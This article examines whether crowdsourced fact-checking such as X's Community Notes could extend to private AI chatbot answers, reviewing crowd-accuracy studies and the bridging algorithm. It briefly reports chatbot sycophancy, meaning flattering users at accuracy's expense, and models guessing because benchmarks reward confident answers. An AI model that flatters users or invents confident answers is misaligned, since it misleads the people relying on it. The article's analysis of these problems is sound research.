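# Can crowdsourced fact-checking extend to private AI conversations?

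## What would crowdsourced checking of a private AI conversation involve?

Crowdsourced fact-checking combines the work or judgments of many people who are not professional fact-checkers. Its best-known forms are Wikipedia, where volunteer editors correct one another's text, and Community Notes, a feature of the social network X. Users who sign up as contributors write short notes that correct or add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone once enough raters with different points of view have found it helpful. X, then called Twitter, began a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built their own versions. All of these systems deal with material that many people can see, whereas an answer from an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok usually has one reader.

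A case from July 2026 shows the difference. On 10 July, a cabin window broke on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany, and a passenger's wife and two others had to pull him back in. A picture supposedly showing the damage then spread widely on social media. In *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) concluded that the picture was fake. Unlike in the real photographs, the whole window frame is missing and glass covers the seats, and the file carries an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools. When Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro about the picture, each described it as real. After the fact check appeared online, all three gave the right answer.

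Suppose a thousand people had asked a chatbot about the picture before then. Anyone who saw the public post could dispute it in a reply or ask for a note, and with enough viewers, some would know what a broken cabin window looks like. Once a note went up, later viewers would see it under the picture. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, the company also notifies some of the people who had already shared or commented on the post. Each of the thousand chatbot users, by contrast, could see only their own answer. If one of them doubted it and pressed the thumbs-down button, the other 999 wouldn't know. The fact check would help people who asked later, but the earlier users would still have the wrong answer in their chat history. They would learn of the mistake only if they asked again or saw the fact check elsewhere.

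A public fact check also doesn't reliably change what chatbots tell people. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, and some persisted after it published its fact checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and Grok did the same with an AI-generated video of a protest. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through developer access, and Google added that the Google models it tested were old, so the count is a poor guide to how often people get wrong answers today.

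### Privacy and the sources of error

"Private" here means hidden from other users. The company that runs the chatbot usually stores the conversations, so it could in principle compare all thousand answers about the Ryanair picture.

Whether the comparison would find anything depends on why the answers are wrong. When a model makes up a false claim, people often call it a hallucination. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this stage produces errors even if the text contains no falsehoods. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow recurring patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In a simplified setting, the rate of invented answers is at least roughly the share of facts that occur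 exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who select models by their scores favour models that guess.

Other errors come from outside the model. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that training text ends at a cutoff date. A chatbot therefore has to search the web for news of a recent flight, and the web contains falsehoods. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, found that chatbots had gone from declining 31% of its questions to none over the preceding year, but had also begun to treat unreliable websites as credible. Human ratings are another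 source of error, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists training on such preferences among the explanations for hallucination. The resulting habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions. They also had four leading models answer each question twice and withhold the answer when the two versions disagreed. This reduced errors, which implies that some invented answers change from one attempt to the next. A correction to such an answer may not apply to anyone else's conversation. A falsehood that circulates in public, like the Ryanair picture, is more likely to produce the same error repeatedly, and a crowd can help much more with errors that recur.

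### Six steps from one user's doubt to a better answer

A complete system has to get through six steps. The table compares them for a public post and a private AI answer.

| Step | Public post | Private AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: someone realises that a claim is false | Any of the viewers may know better | Only the person who asked can notice |
| Report: that person tells someone who can act | A menu option, a reply or a proposed note | A thumbs-down, a flag or a complaint in the chat |
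| Pool: reports about the same claim come together | Everyone is looking at the same post | Someone has to match differently worded answers across separate conversations |
| Judge: people decide whether the claim is false and the correction sound | Raters can read the post | Raters need access to the text, or to a version without personal details |
| Deliver: the correction reaches people who met the claim or will meet it | The note sits under the post | The company has to find the conversations where the claim appears |
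| Correct the model: the claim stops appearing in new answers | No counterpart, since the post stays as it was | One repair can change every later answer |

When everyone is looking at the same post, public visibility pools their input automatically. Even on social media, this advantage shrinks when people upload copies. Meta runs software that detects identical or nearly identical posts, then asks contributors whether a note should go on those as well. Visibility also provides most of what people need to notice errors and receive corrections. It gives raters something to read but doesn't improve their judgment, and reporting requires a button in both public and private settings. Visibility makes correction possible, but it doesn't make it likely. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the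 false claims it examined about the US midterm elections went without a note.

Noticing an error may be the hardest step to replace. People often ask a chatbot about something because they don't know the answer, so they are badly placed to spot a wrong one. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes a made-up condition, "bixonimania", that Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT all presented as real in April 2024. Some of their answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention the disease, and someone asking such a question has no reason to suspect the name. The same false claim can also appear in answers to questions that have few words in common, which complicates pooling.

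In the last step, chatbots have an advantage over public posts. A false post can have thousands of authors and copies, and a note doesn't change any of them. One model produces all thousand chatbot answers, so fixing it would reach every later user, including those who would never have noticed the error.

### Four possible designs

The closest equivalent to Community Notes would be a note shown to other people who ask the same thing. If one user established that the Ryanair picture was a fake, the next person to upload it would see a note beneath the chatbot's answer, even if the model still got it wrong. This requires claim matching, which means recognising when two differently worded texts make the same factual claim.

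Alternatively, a user could voluntarily publish a conversation and ask others to check it. The conversation is then an ordinary public post, so whatever works for checking posts can work for it. However, people will mainly publish answers that they already doubt and do not mind showing to strangers, which probably excludes much of what they ask about their health, money and families. The correction also reaches only those who read the published page, and there may be nobody among them who got the same answer.

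A company can also use reports without showing anyone a note, by turning them into a test set. It asks each new model the reported questions and counts the remaining errors, as OpenAI has done with conversations that users flagged as containing a factual error. This measures whether a model has improved, but does not itself correct the errors.

Training is a more direct use of feedback. The company converts ratings into a reward signal, a score used to make some answers more likely and others less likely. But users may reward the answers they like. A person with a false belief may give a correct answer a thumbs-down, and training on enough of those ratings would make the model more sycophantic.

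It is debatable whether test sets and training feedback count as crowdsourced fact-checking. Users report problems, but the company decides what is true, or nobody does in the case of raw ratings, whereas on X the crowd's main job is to judge.

### "Community notes for everything"

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes extending notes to the whole web in *Design Sketches* (2025). Under "community notes for everything", browser software would show a small card with context beside questionable claims on any site. AI systems would write the notes and link them to longer reports with sources. Classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find a note helpful, so that it could appear before many readers had rated it. The predictions would then be checked against readers'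 actual reactions.

The note-writing part already exists on X, which admitted its first AI note writer in September 2025. A year later, one AI writer, the Community Writer, was writing 41% of all proposed notes, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

As written, the proposal does not cover AI answers. Forethought discusses them only under related ideas, such as public tests of how honest and well calibrated AI systems are, and "provenance tracing", which would let a reader trace any claim, including one from an AI system, back to its evidence. Browser software could presumably put a card on a chatbot's page as easily as on a newspaper's, but the cost per reader would be much higher. Forethought guesses that checking a tweet and drafting a note takes about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly $0.01 to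 $0.10 at 2025 prices, which it calls cheap for anything with thousands of readers but possibly prohibitive if done separately for each reader.

A 450-word chatbot answer is about as long as ten tweets, so a full check would cost $0.10 to $1 and serve one reader. If a thousand people had received the same tweet-length claim and the system recognised it each time, one check would cost at most a hundredth of a cent per person, plus the cost of the matching. The small audience is also a problem for the classifiers, which predict the reactions of a large readership and can't be tested against one when the answer is private.

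### Design choices that change when the text is private

In *Beyond Community Notes*, Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies and compared the systems of X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube, which they call "crowdsourced context systems". Users of these systems supply context that helps others interpret a post, the post stays up, and the platform runs the process. Their framework sorts the design choices into six aspects: participation, inputs, curation, presentation, platform treatment and transparency. It concerns social media posts, and each aspect looks different for a private AI answer.

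Participation covers who may do what. On all four platforms, contributors can add notes to posts they come across, but they wouldn't come across other people's private chats. YouTube's arrangement, in which users write notes and outside raters paid by YouTube assess them, may be the easiest to adapt. An AI company could likewise pass reported answers to a small, vetted group. Fewer strangers would read the text, but the crowd would be smaller and less varied.

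A social media post is usually short, whereas an AI answer can contain dozens of claims and refer to personal details from earlier in the conversation. Contributors should probably check a single claim, which someone has rewritten so that it makes sense on its own.

Curation, the selection of notes for display, changes most. All four platforms use bridging, which ranks notes by approval from people who usually disagree, not by total approval. Bridging requires many people to rate the same note and a record of how each person has rated other notes. Meta, for example, ignores a contributor's ratings until they have made ten. A private AI answer has only one reader, so bridging cannot begin until someone shares the claim outside the conversation.

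Private AI conversations have an advantage in presentation because a chatbot company that stores them already has the records needed to notify every user who saw a claim, provided that it can find the claim in those records. Lloyd and colleagues list notifying every user who saw the original post as an option, but they found it on none of the four platforms.

Platform treatment is what the platform does with a post once it has a note. The four companies say they do not demote such posts. An AI company's own product wrote the answer, so the company can replace it instead of adding a note. But the company also has a stake in the verdict, because every note is about a fault in something it sells. X does not let its staff edit notes, and Meta does not let the author of a post remove one. A chatbot company would be both author and platform, so it would need a similar rule to limit its own control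 over notes.

The last aspect is transparency. X publishes its selection code, notes and ratings so outsiders can audit the process, while the other three keep theirs closed. An AI company could publish the rewritten claims, notes and ratings without releasing any conversations. Outsiders could then check how the raters had voted, but not whether a rewritten claim was faithful to what the chatbot had told the user, or how many reports had never reached a rater.

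## How accurate are crowds at judging whether a claim is true?

Individually, many people are only a little better than chance at judging whether a claim is true. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) showed 376 people 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them false, and gave them 20 seconds per claim to say how likely it was to be true. The average participant correctly judged whether a claim was more likely to be true or false 62% of the time. Crowdsourced fact-checking therefore depends on a group being considerably more accurate than its members.

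### Majority votes and shared errors

Imagine raters who are each right 65% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated. Three of them reach the right verdict if all three are right, which happens 27.5% of the time (0.65³), or if exactly two are, which happens 44.4% of the time (3 × 0.65² × 0.35). That makes about 72%. Fifteen raters need at least eight correct votes, and adding up the chances of eight, nine and so on up to fifteen gives about 89%:

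$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.65^{k}\, 0.35^{15-k} \approx 0.89$$

The majority is more accurate than its individual members because different people are wrong about each claim, so wrong votes seldom outnumber correct ones. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows, if each voter is right more than half the time and makes mistakes independently of the others.

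Suppose raters are still right 65% of the time on average, but one claim in five rests on a misconception that most people share, and each rater has only a 30% chance of judging such a claim correctly. Each rater must then be right about 74% of the time on the other claims. A majority vote of fifteen raters gets 98% of the other claims right but only 5% of the claims based on misconceptions, for an overall accuracy of 79%. On the misconceptions, the majority does much worse than one rater picked at random, and adding raters makes it worse still. Overall accuracy levels off at about 80%, however many raters are added.

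A crowd's answers can vary widely even when its errors are correlated, a distinction Douven (2026) draws in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*. For example, two raters can assign very different probabilities to a claim and both lean toward the wrong verdict.

People in real crowds seem to make many of the same errors. In the experiment by Stinson and colleagues, the accuracy of majority votes only approached 70%, even with large groups. If participants had made unrelated mistakes on equally hard claims, a majority vote of 11 people would have been correct about 80% of the time, and a vote of 101 people more than 99% of the time. Nobody saw other people's answers before rating a claim, so copying can't explain the shortfall. More likely, participants relied on the same limited facts. This also helps explain why very large crowds add little. *Collective intelligence of random small crowds* describes earlier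 research in which groups gained little beyond 8 to 12 members and large groups lost accuracy on hard tasks.

### Two experiments on news articles

Researchers can check a crowd's judgments of general-knowledge claims against known answers. For news, they usually measure how well the crowd agrees with professional fact-checkers, who also disagree among themselves. Two experiments that used this measure reached different conclusions. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) concluded that small groups of ordinary people could match fact-checkers, but *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) concluded that they could not.

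| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 that Facebook's software had picked out for checking, 109 of them political | 135 popular stories from low-quality sources on the left, on the right and with no clear slant |
| Age when rated | Often months or years | At most 72 hours |
| What lay raters read | Headline and opening sentence | Whole article |
| Lay raters | 1,128 US workers from the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 20 articles each | About 90 US adults per article, from a survey firm |
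| Political balance | Equal weight to Democrats and Republicans | Both random and ideologically balanced crowds |
| Professionals | Three fact-checkers | Six fact-checkers |

Allen and colleagues averaged each rater's answers to seven questions about an article's accuracy and measured how closely the results correlated with the scores of three fact-checkers who had researched the articles. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. When lay raters could see the publisher's name, the average score from a crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66,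 which was significantly higher. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

Godel and colleagues measured how often a crowd's most common verdict on an article matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict. The crowds ranged from one to 25 people, according to CSMaP's *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* (2021), a summary from the team's research centre at New York University. In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021), the researchers reported that the crowds were less than 63% accurate, whether or not they were politically balanced. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Applying machine learning to the ratings of 25 ordinary people raised the crowd's accuracy to 68%, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

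Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Allen and colleagues also report that in pairs of articles where most fact-checkers called only one true, a crowd of 26 rates that one higher 86% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable to the 63%, because ranking two articles is easier than deciding whether a single article is false. When their crowd classified individual articles as true or not true, it was right 74% of the time where the fact-checkers had disagreed and 83% where they had been unanimous.

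The method of comparison with fact-checkers also favoured the crowd. Allen and colleagues compared lay raters with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared the fact-checkers with one another individually. An average is less erratic than one person's scores, so it is easier to correlate with. By a rough calculation, the crowd's correlation of 0.66 with the average is equivalent to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, which is below the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) cite an appendix of the original paper confirming that the crowd did slightly worse than one professional on equal terms. They also note that with only 135 articles, the margin of error in the Godel experiment is about plus or minus eight percentage points, so chance could account for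 much of the gap between crowd and fact-checker.

The two results are therefore closer than the conclusions drawn from them suggest, but the tasks also differed. In *A Modest Ox*, Godel's team used only news from low-quality sources, and raters saw the stories before most corrections had appeared. The paper mentions unpublished research in which people judged mainstream news more accurately than news from low-quality sources.

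### Letting raters look for evidence

Resnick and colleagues had a larger group of raters judge 368 articles taken from both experiments. Under each of three procedures, every article got ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives, who scored how misleading it was on a seven-point scale. In the first procedure, raters only read the article. In the second, they also had to search the web and paste in a link to the best evidence they found. In the third, they did not search but looked through links that the searchers had submitted. Four journalists rated the same articles, and the researchers tested how well panels of lay raters and panels of journalists could predict the rating of a journalist outside the panel.

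Matching one journalist took about eight lay raters who only read the article, or three or four who also searched. About 15 raters who searched did as well as three journalists, while even 54 who only read the article couldn't match two journalists. Raters who reviewed other people's links agreed with one another more than those who searched, but in larger groups they predicted the journalists' judgments less well. Looking at the same links may have led them to make the same mistakes.

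Some of the benefit may come from the people who stayed in the search group having been more diligent to begin with. The search task was more demanding, and only 622 of the 2,185 people assigned to it qualified, compared with 623 of the 1,530 assigned to plain reading.

The rerun also helps explain why Godel and colleagues got a worse result. On the low-quality articles from their experiment, groups of 19 or more of Resnick's raters could beat three journalists, so the choice of articles is probably not the main reason. But Resnick's raters saw the articles weeks or months after publication, when a search could turn up corrections. A crowd that searches is probably much better at checking an old claim about history or medicine than a photo of a plane accident from that morning.

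Newer field evidence is more limited. *Monitoring misinformation, building discernment* (Kruger, Howe and Saletta, 2026) describes a project that trained volunteers to submit misleading posts from their own feeds and classify one another's submissions during Australia's 2025 election. Only 90 of the 419 people who signed up contributed anything. An independent assessor agreed with the crowd in 81% of cases, but checked only 30 posts, 24 of which the crowd had called false. Agreement was moderate after correcting for chance. Volunteers could also see earlier classifications before adding their own, so their judgments were not fully independent.

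### Partisanship and skill

Partisans judge claims differently, but a politically balanced crowd can offset much of this bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* describes research in which Democrats and Republicans were each more likely to flag the other side's content as misleading. Averaging their judgments cancels these biases if they are about equally strong, but it doesn't correct a misconception that both sides hold.

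In the experiment by Allen and colleagues, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced one. Resnick and colleagues found a similar difference between liberals and conservatives. They warn that liberal raters may have judged the articles more accurately, or the journalists may have shared the liberal raters' leanings. Searching raised the correlation between average liberal and average conservative ratings from 0.82 to 0.88, and reviewing shared links raised it to 0.90.

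Discussing claims with someone who supports the opposing party can also improve accuracy. In *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians* (Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues, 2023), 180 Argentinians judged 20 statements by politicians, half of them false. They got about 12 right on their own. Some then spent a minute discussing each disagreement with a partner and revised their answers. Compared with people who had no discussion, they became more accurate only when their partner supported the opposing party. A second experiment, in which 240 people saw others' judgments without discussing them, had the same pattern. Contact between raters makes their votes less independent, but here it also gave them knowledge or doubts that people on their own side lacked.

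Picking better raters helps less than one might expect. Allen and colleagues tried restricting the crowd to people with above-average political knowledge, or with above-average scores on a test of analytical thinking. This did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of raters needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Weaker raters still knew something, and much of their random error cancelled out. In Godel's study, the most knowledgeable raters reached 64%, hardly more than everyone else.

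In the experiment by Stinson and colleagues, averaging people's probabilities instead of counting votes raised accuracy from about 70% to 75%, because confident answers then counted for more. A statistical model that also accounted for how accurate and how overconfident each person was reached about 83%. It estimated both the raters' reliability and the truth of the claims from the pattern of ratings, without an answer key. However, it needs many ratings from each person, so it would suit a standing panel better than chatbot users who report only one error a year.

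### From news articles to AI answers

Needing only 15 to 25 people would help with private conversations, because a claim wouldn't need a large audience once someone had taken it out of the chat. A company could pay a panel to judge it. Participants in these experiments rated articles that were assigned to them or offered as paid tasks, so the experiments are closer to such a panel than to Community Notes, where volunteers choose what to rate. The accuracy of the notes that X publishes is a separate question.

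It is less clear that a panel would judge AI answers as well as news. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on pooled judgments of chatbot answers. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) covers crowd judgments of AI-made material, but the material is deepfake videos. *But it sounded confident* is more relevant because it had laypeople individually judge medical advice from a chatbot. They largely agreed with the accurate advice, but they were strongly sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios and showed notable agreement with it in others. Pooling would help in the sceptical cases, but where most people accept bad advice, a majority vote would endorse it almost every time, as in the misconception example.

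Choosing raters by skill also matters more for specialised questions. Suppose 12 people are guessing about a drug interaction and three pharmacists are each right 90% of the time. If all 15 vote independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. A majority vote of the pharmacists alone would be right 97% of the time. Allen and colleagues could keep their weaker raters because those people knew something about the news. People who are only guessing can outvote the experts, so a panel for AI answers would need to match claims to raters who know the subject.

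Raters would also have fewer clues. Showing the publisher's name slightly improved the crowd's agreement with fact-checkers in the Allen experiment, but a chatbot's answers don't come from different publishers with different track records. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), more than half of the users who had encountered made-up answers said they recognised them mainly by poor quality, a clue that is missing when a false answer is fluent and well organised. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) adds that false details are harder for human checkers to find when accurate information surrounds them.

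When a crowd checks a long AI answer, it can reject more true claims than false ones, because most of the claims may be true. The news experiments largely avoided this problem because their articles came from suspect sources or from software that looked for likely falsehoods. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of them false, and a crowd judges any claim correctly 89% of the time. The crowd will probably catch the false claim, but it will also reject about two true ones, so about 70% of its rejections will be mistaken. It would do much better if it judged only claims that users had reported. If half of those reports were justified, 89% of its rejections would be right. However, the crowd would then depend on a single reader to pick out doubtful claims, and annotators often miss errors in chatbot text.

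Checking every claim would also be expensive. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 for each rating that included a search, so four ratings, roughly enough to match one journalist's judgment, cost $4. At those 2020 rates, checking an answer with 20 claims for a single reader would cost $80.

Independent ratings may be harder to get than they were in 2020. In the survey *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers reported seeing responses written by AI. Raters checking a chatbot's claim may well ask a chatbot about it. This could make each rater more accurate on average, but if all 15 consult the model that made the error, or another trained on the same false web pages, their combined votes may be little more informative than a single vote.

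## How does Community Notes decide which notes to show?

Raters on Community Notes judge whether a note is helpful, whereas crowds in the experiments on news articles judged whether a story was true. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. X's software infers who tends to disagree from how each person rated earlier notes, so nobody has to declare a political view.

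### From draft to display

To join Community Notes, a person needs at least six months on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the site's rules (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). New contributors can only rate notes. Their "rating impact" rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and they can write notes once it reaches 5. Ordinary users can request a note on a post, and if enough do, X alerts the contributors whose own notes have done best.

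A new note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and its status can change to "Currently Rated Helpful" or "Currently Rated Not Helpful". X displays the note under the post if it is rated Helpful. The software keeps recalculating the status as ratings arrive, so a note can later lose it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that reached Helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later, after a Telegram channel had urged its subscribers to vote it down.

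X doesn't count everyone's ratings. Under the rules in X's *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a person must first have rated at least ten notes that have five or more ratings each. The software scores all the notes, drops the raters with poor records, and then scores the notes again. A rater's record is

$$\frac{s - 10h}{t}$$

where *t* is the number of ratings the person made too early to have known the outcome, on notes that later got a definite status. Of these, *s* matched that status. The penalty *h* counts the notes that the person called helpful but that other raters overwhelmingly marked as abusive. The record must be at least 0.66. Someone with 22 matches out of 30 scores 0.73 and stays in, but a single abusive note rated helpful would cut that to 0.40. Raters who also write notes need at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one. During the pilot, filters of this kind removed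 roughly half of all raters and ratings. They reward agreement with the eventual status, so a rater who is right when the consensus is wrong loses standing.

Once a note reaches the required score, X waits at least 30 minutes for further ratings, and up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. Raters can also tick reasons for their verdict, including "Incorrect". X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) explains that if this tag is surprisingly common among raters who would not be expected to use it on that note, the note needs a higher score, and X may block it entirely. The same document adds a quick way to reject bad notes, under which a note becomes Not Helpful if at least three raters on each side have rated it and its average rating is no more than 0.4 on either side and no more than 0.3 across the two.

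### The model behind the score

Twitter's own researchers published the scoring method. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the name of the pilot, start from a table with one row per rater and one column per note. A cell contains 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not, and nearly all the cells are empty. Matrix factorization looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. The predicted rating of note *n* by rater *u* is

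$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. Some people approve of nearly everything.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single number that can be positive or negative. If both have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating. If the signs differ, it lowers it.
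- $i_n$ is the approval that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. This is the note's helpfulness score.

The viewpoint numbers come entirely from past ratings. Meta gives the example of three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos helpful, and Maria rates all five not helpful. If all three later rate a new football note helpful, Maria's agreement with the other two is more informative than their agreement with each other.

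The software chooses all the numbers at once by penalised least squares, which means minimising

$$\sum_{u,n}(r_{un}-\hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big) + 0.03\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big)$$

The first part adds up the squared prediction errors over all the ratings people made. The rest is a penalty for using large numbers, which limits how much a handful of ratings can affect the model's estimates. The estimate of a new rater's viewpoint therefore starts close to zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out a weakness of this approach in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. The model treats a rater it has little data on as neutral, and approval from neutral raters counts most towards a note's score.

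The model penalizes the three intercepts, μ, $i_u$ and $i_n$, five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. Suppose only people from one camp have rated a note, and all of them like it. The note may be good, which would mean a high $i_n$, or it may merely suit that camp, which would mean a high $f_n$. The ratings fit both explanations equally well, but viewpoint carries the smaller penalty, so the model attributes most of the approval to it. To get a high $i_n$, a note needs approval from both camps, which viewpoint can't explain.

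In the 2022 version, a note became Helpful at a score of 0.40 or more and Not Helpful at −0.08 or less. Notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

### Eight raters and two notes

In a simple example, earlier ratings have placed four people in a blue camp, with a viewpoint of +1, and four in a green camp, with a viewpoint of −1. None of them is unusually lenient or strict, and μ is 0.3. All four blue raters approve of a one-sided note and all four green raters reject it. Three people in each camp approve of a cross-camp note.

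With the raters' numbers fixed and the camps equal in size, the minimisation has a simple solution. Subtract μ from each rating, which gives 0.7 for an approval and −0.3 for a rejection. Then add up the results and divide by the number of raters plus the penalty:

$$i_n^{\text{one-sided}} = \frac{4(0.7)-4(0.3)}{8.15} \approx 0.20 \qquad i_n^{\text{cross-camp}} = \frac{6(0.7)-2(0.3)}{8.15} \approx 0.44$$

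The note's viewpoint comes from a similar sum in which the green raters' results change sign and the penalty is 0.03.

| | One-sided note | Cross-camp note |
|---|---|---|
| Blue raters who approve | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Green raters who approve | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Overall approval | 50% | 75% |
| Viewpoint, $f_n$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Score, $i_n$ | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Status at a threshold of 0.40 | Needs More Ratings | Helpful |

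The cross-camp note would also win a simple vote. But suppose 36 more blue raters all approve of the one-sided note, so that 40 of its 44 raters (91%) like it. Birdwatch originally required 84% approval, as the team that built it recalls in an interview (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, in *The Making of Community Notes*). Under that rule, the one-sided note would now pass and the cross-camp note would fail. Under bridging, the one-sided note would still score 0.20, because the model already predicted a rating of about 1 from any blue rater (0.3 + 0.20 + 0.50).

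The effect of the heavier penalty is clearest when only one camp has rated a note. If only five blue raters have seen a note and all approve, it scores about 0.12, and it would still score about 0.12 with 40 blue raters. With a penalty of 0.03 on everything, the note with five raters would score about 0.35.

### Does bridging choose better notes?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in a survey experiment with Twitter users who were not part of the pilot. They showed some respondents, chosen at random, only tweets that contributors had annotated, and showed others the notes as well. Both groups then said whether they agreed with each tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweets and notes and judged how helpful the notes were.

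In December 2021, researchers tested several ways of selecting notes in an experiment with 7,387 people and 38 notes. Notes chosen by matrix factorization made people 41% less likely to agree with the misleading claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. They also seemed more helpful than notes chosen by the simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. When the team repeated the experiment in April 2022 with 15,935 people and 46 newer notes, agreement fell by about 26%. Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the notes helpful.

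The drop from 41% to 26% isn't surprising. The researchers, who all worked for Twitter, used the December results to choose their algorithm, and the algorithm that does best in such a comparison tends to have benefited from luck. The April test also admitted notes that scored too low for display, which probably weakened the effect. It did not include the old 84% rule, so the evidence that bridging informs people better than that rule comes mainly from the December survey.

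The result also depended on the question. When respondents were asked how accurate the tweet was, instead of whether they agreed with its claim, the notes had no significant effect. The researchers suspect some people accepted the correction but still felt the tweet expressed a larger truth.

Twitter replaced the majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022. For *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes from before and after the change. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clearer drawback was that bridging gave fewer notes a definite status than the majority rule did. Contributors also became less neatly divided into two camps after the change, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from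 32% to 39%. People may have begun to rate differently once support from one side was no longer enough, but the study had no control group, so other changes at Twitter might also explain the shift.

### Agreement is not the same as truth

The formula does not measure whether a note is accurate. A note that repeats a misconception shared by both camps can score well, while a true correction that one camp rejects is not shown, like the one-sided note in the example.

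Baxter and colleagues argue that agreement and accuracy go together in practice, because people who disagree about a lot tend to approve of the same note only when it is very accurate. This seems most plausible when anyone can check the evidence. One of their examples is a note saying that a video shows a bombing from two years ago, not the current conflict. Even bitter opponents can check this by comparing the video with the older footage.

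They also defend holding back some correct notes, arguing that a note one side dismisses as biased won't inform that side, and that showing it may reduce trust in the whole system. This makes sense if the goal is to change minds across the political spectrum. But a reader who only wants to know whether a post is true may miss a sound correction because other people disliked it.

X publishes notes on some subjects much more often than on others. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, sorted notes by keyword and found that X had published 27.2% of those about scams and fraud and 22.2% of those about cryptocurrency, but only 9.0% for COVID and vaccines, 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. These figures don't show how many of the unpublished notes were correct, and contributors may write worse notes when they are angry. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti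 (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, also concluded that polarizing content is undermoderated, using 1.9 million notes and data on political positions in 13 countries. X is likely to hold back a true note about vote counting if supporters of the losing party refuse to accept it, which is also when false claims about vote counting can do the most damage.

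### Disagreement that doesn't fit on one line

Each rater has only one viewpoint number, so the model can represent only one kind of disagreement. Two people may vote for the same party but disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. If both find a note helpful, they have agreed despite a real difference, but the model may have given them the same viewpoint number.

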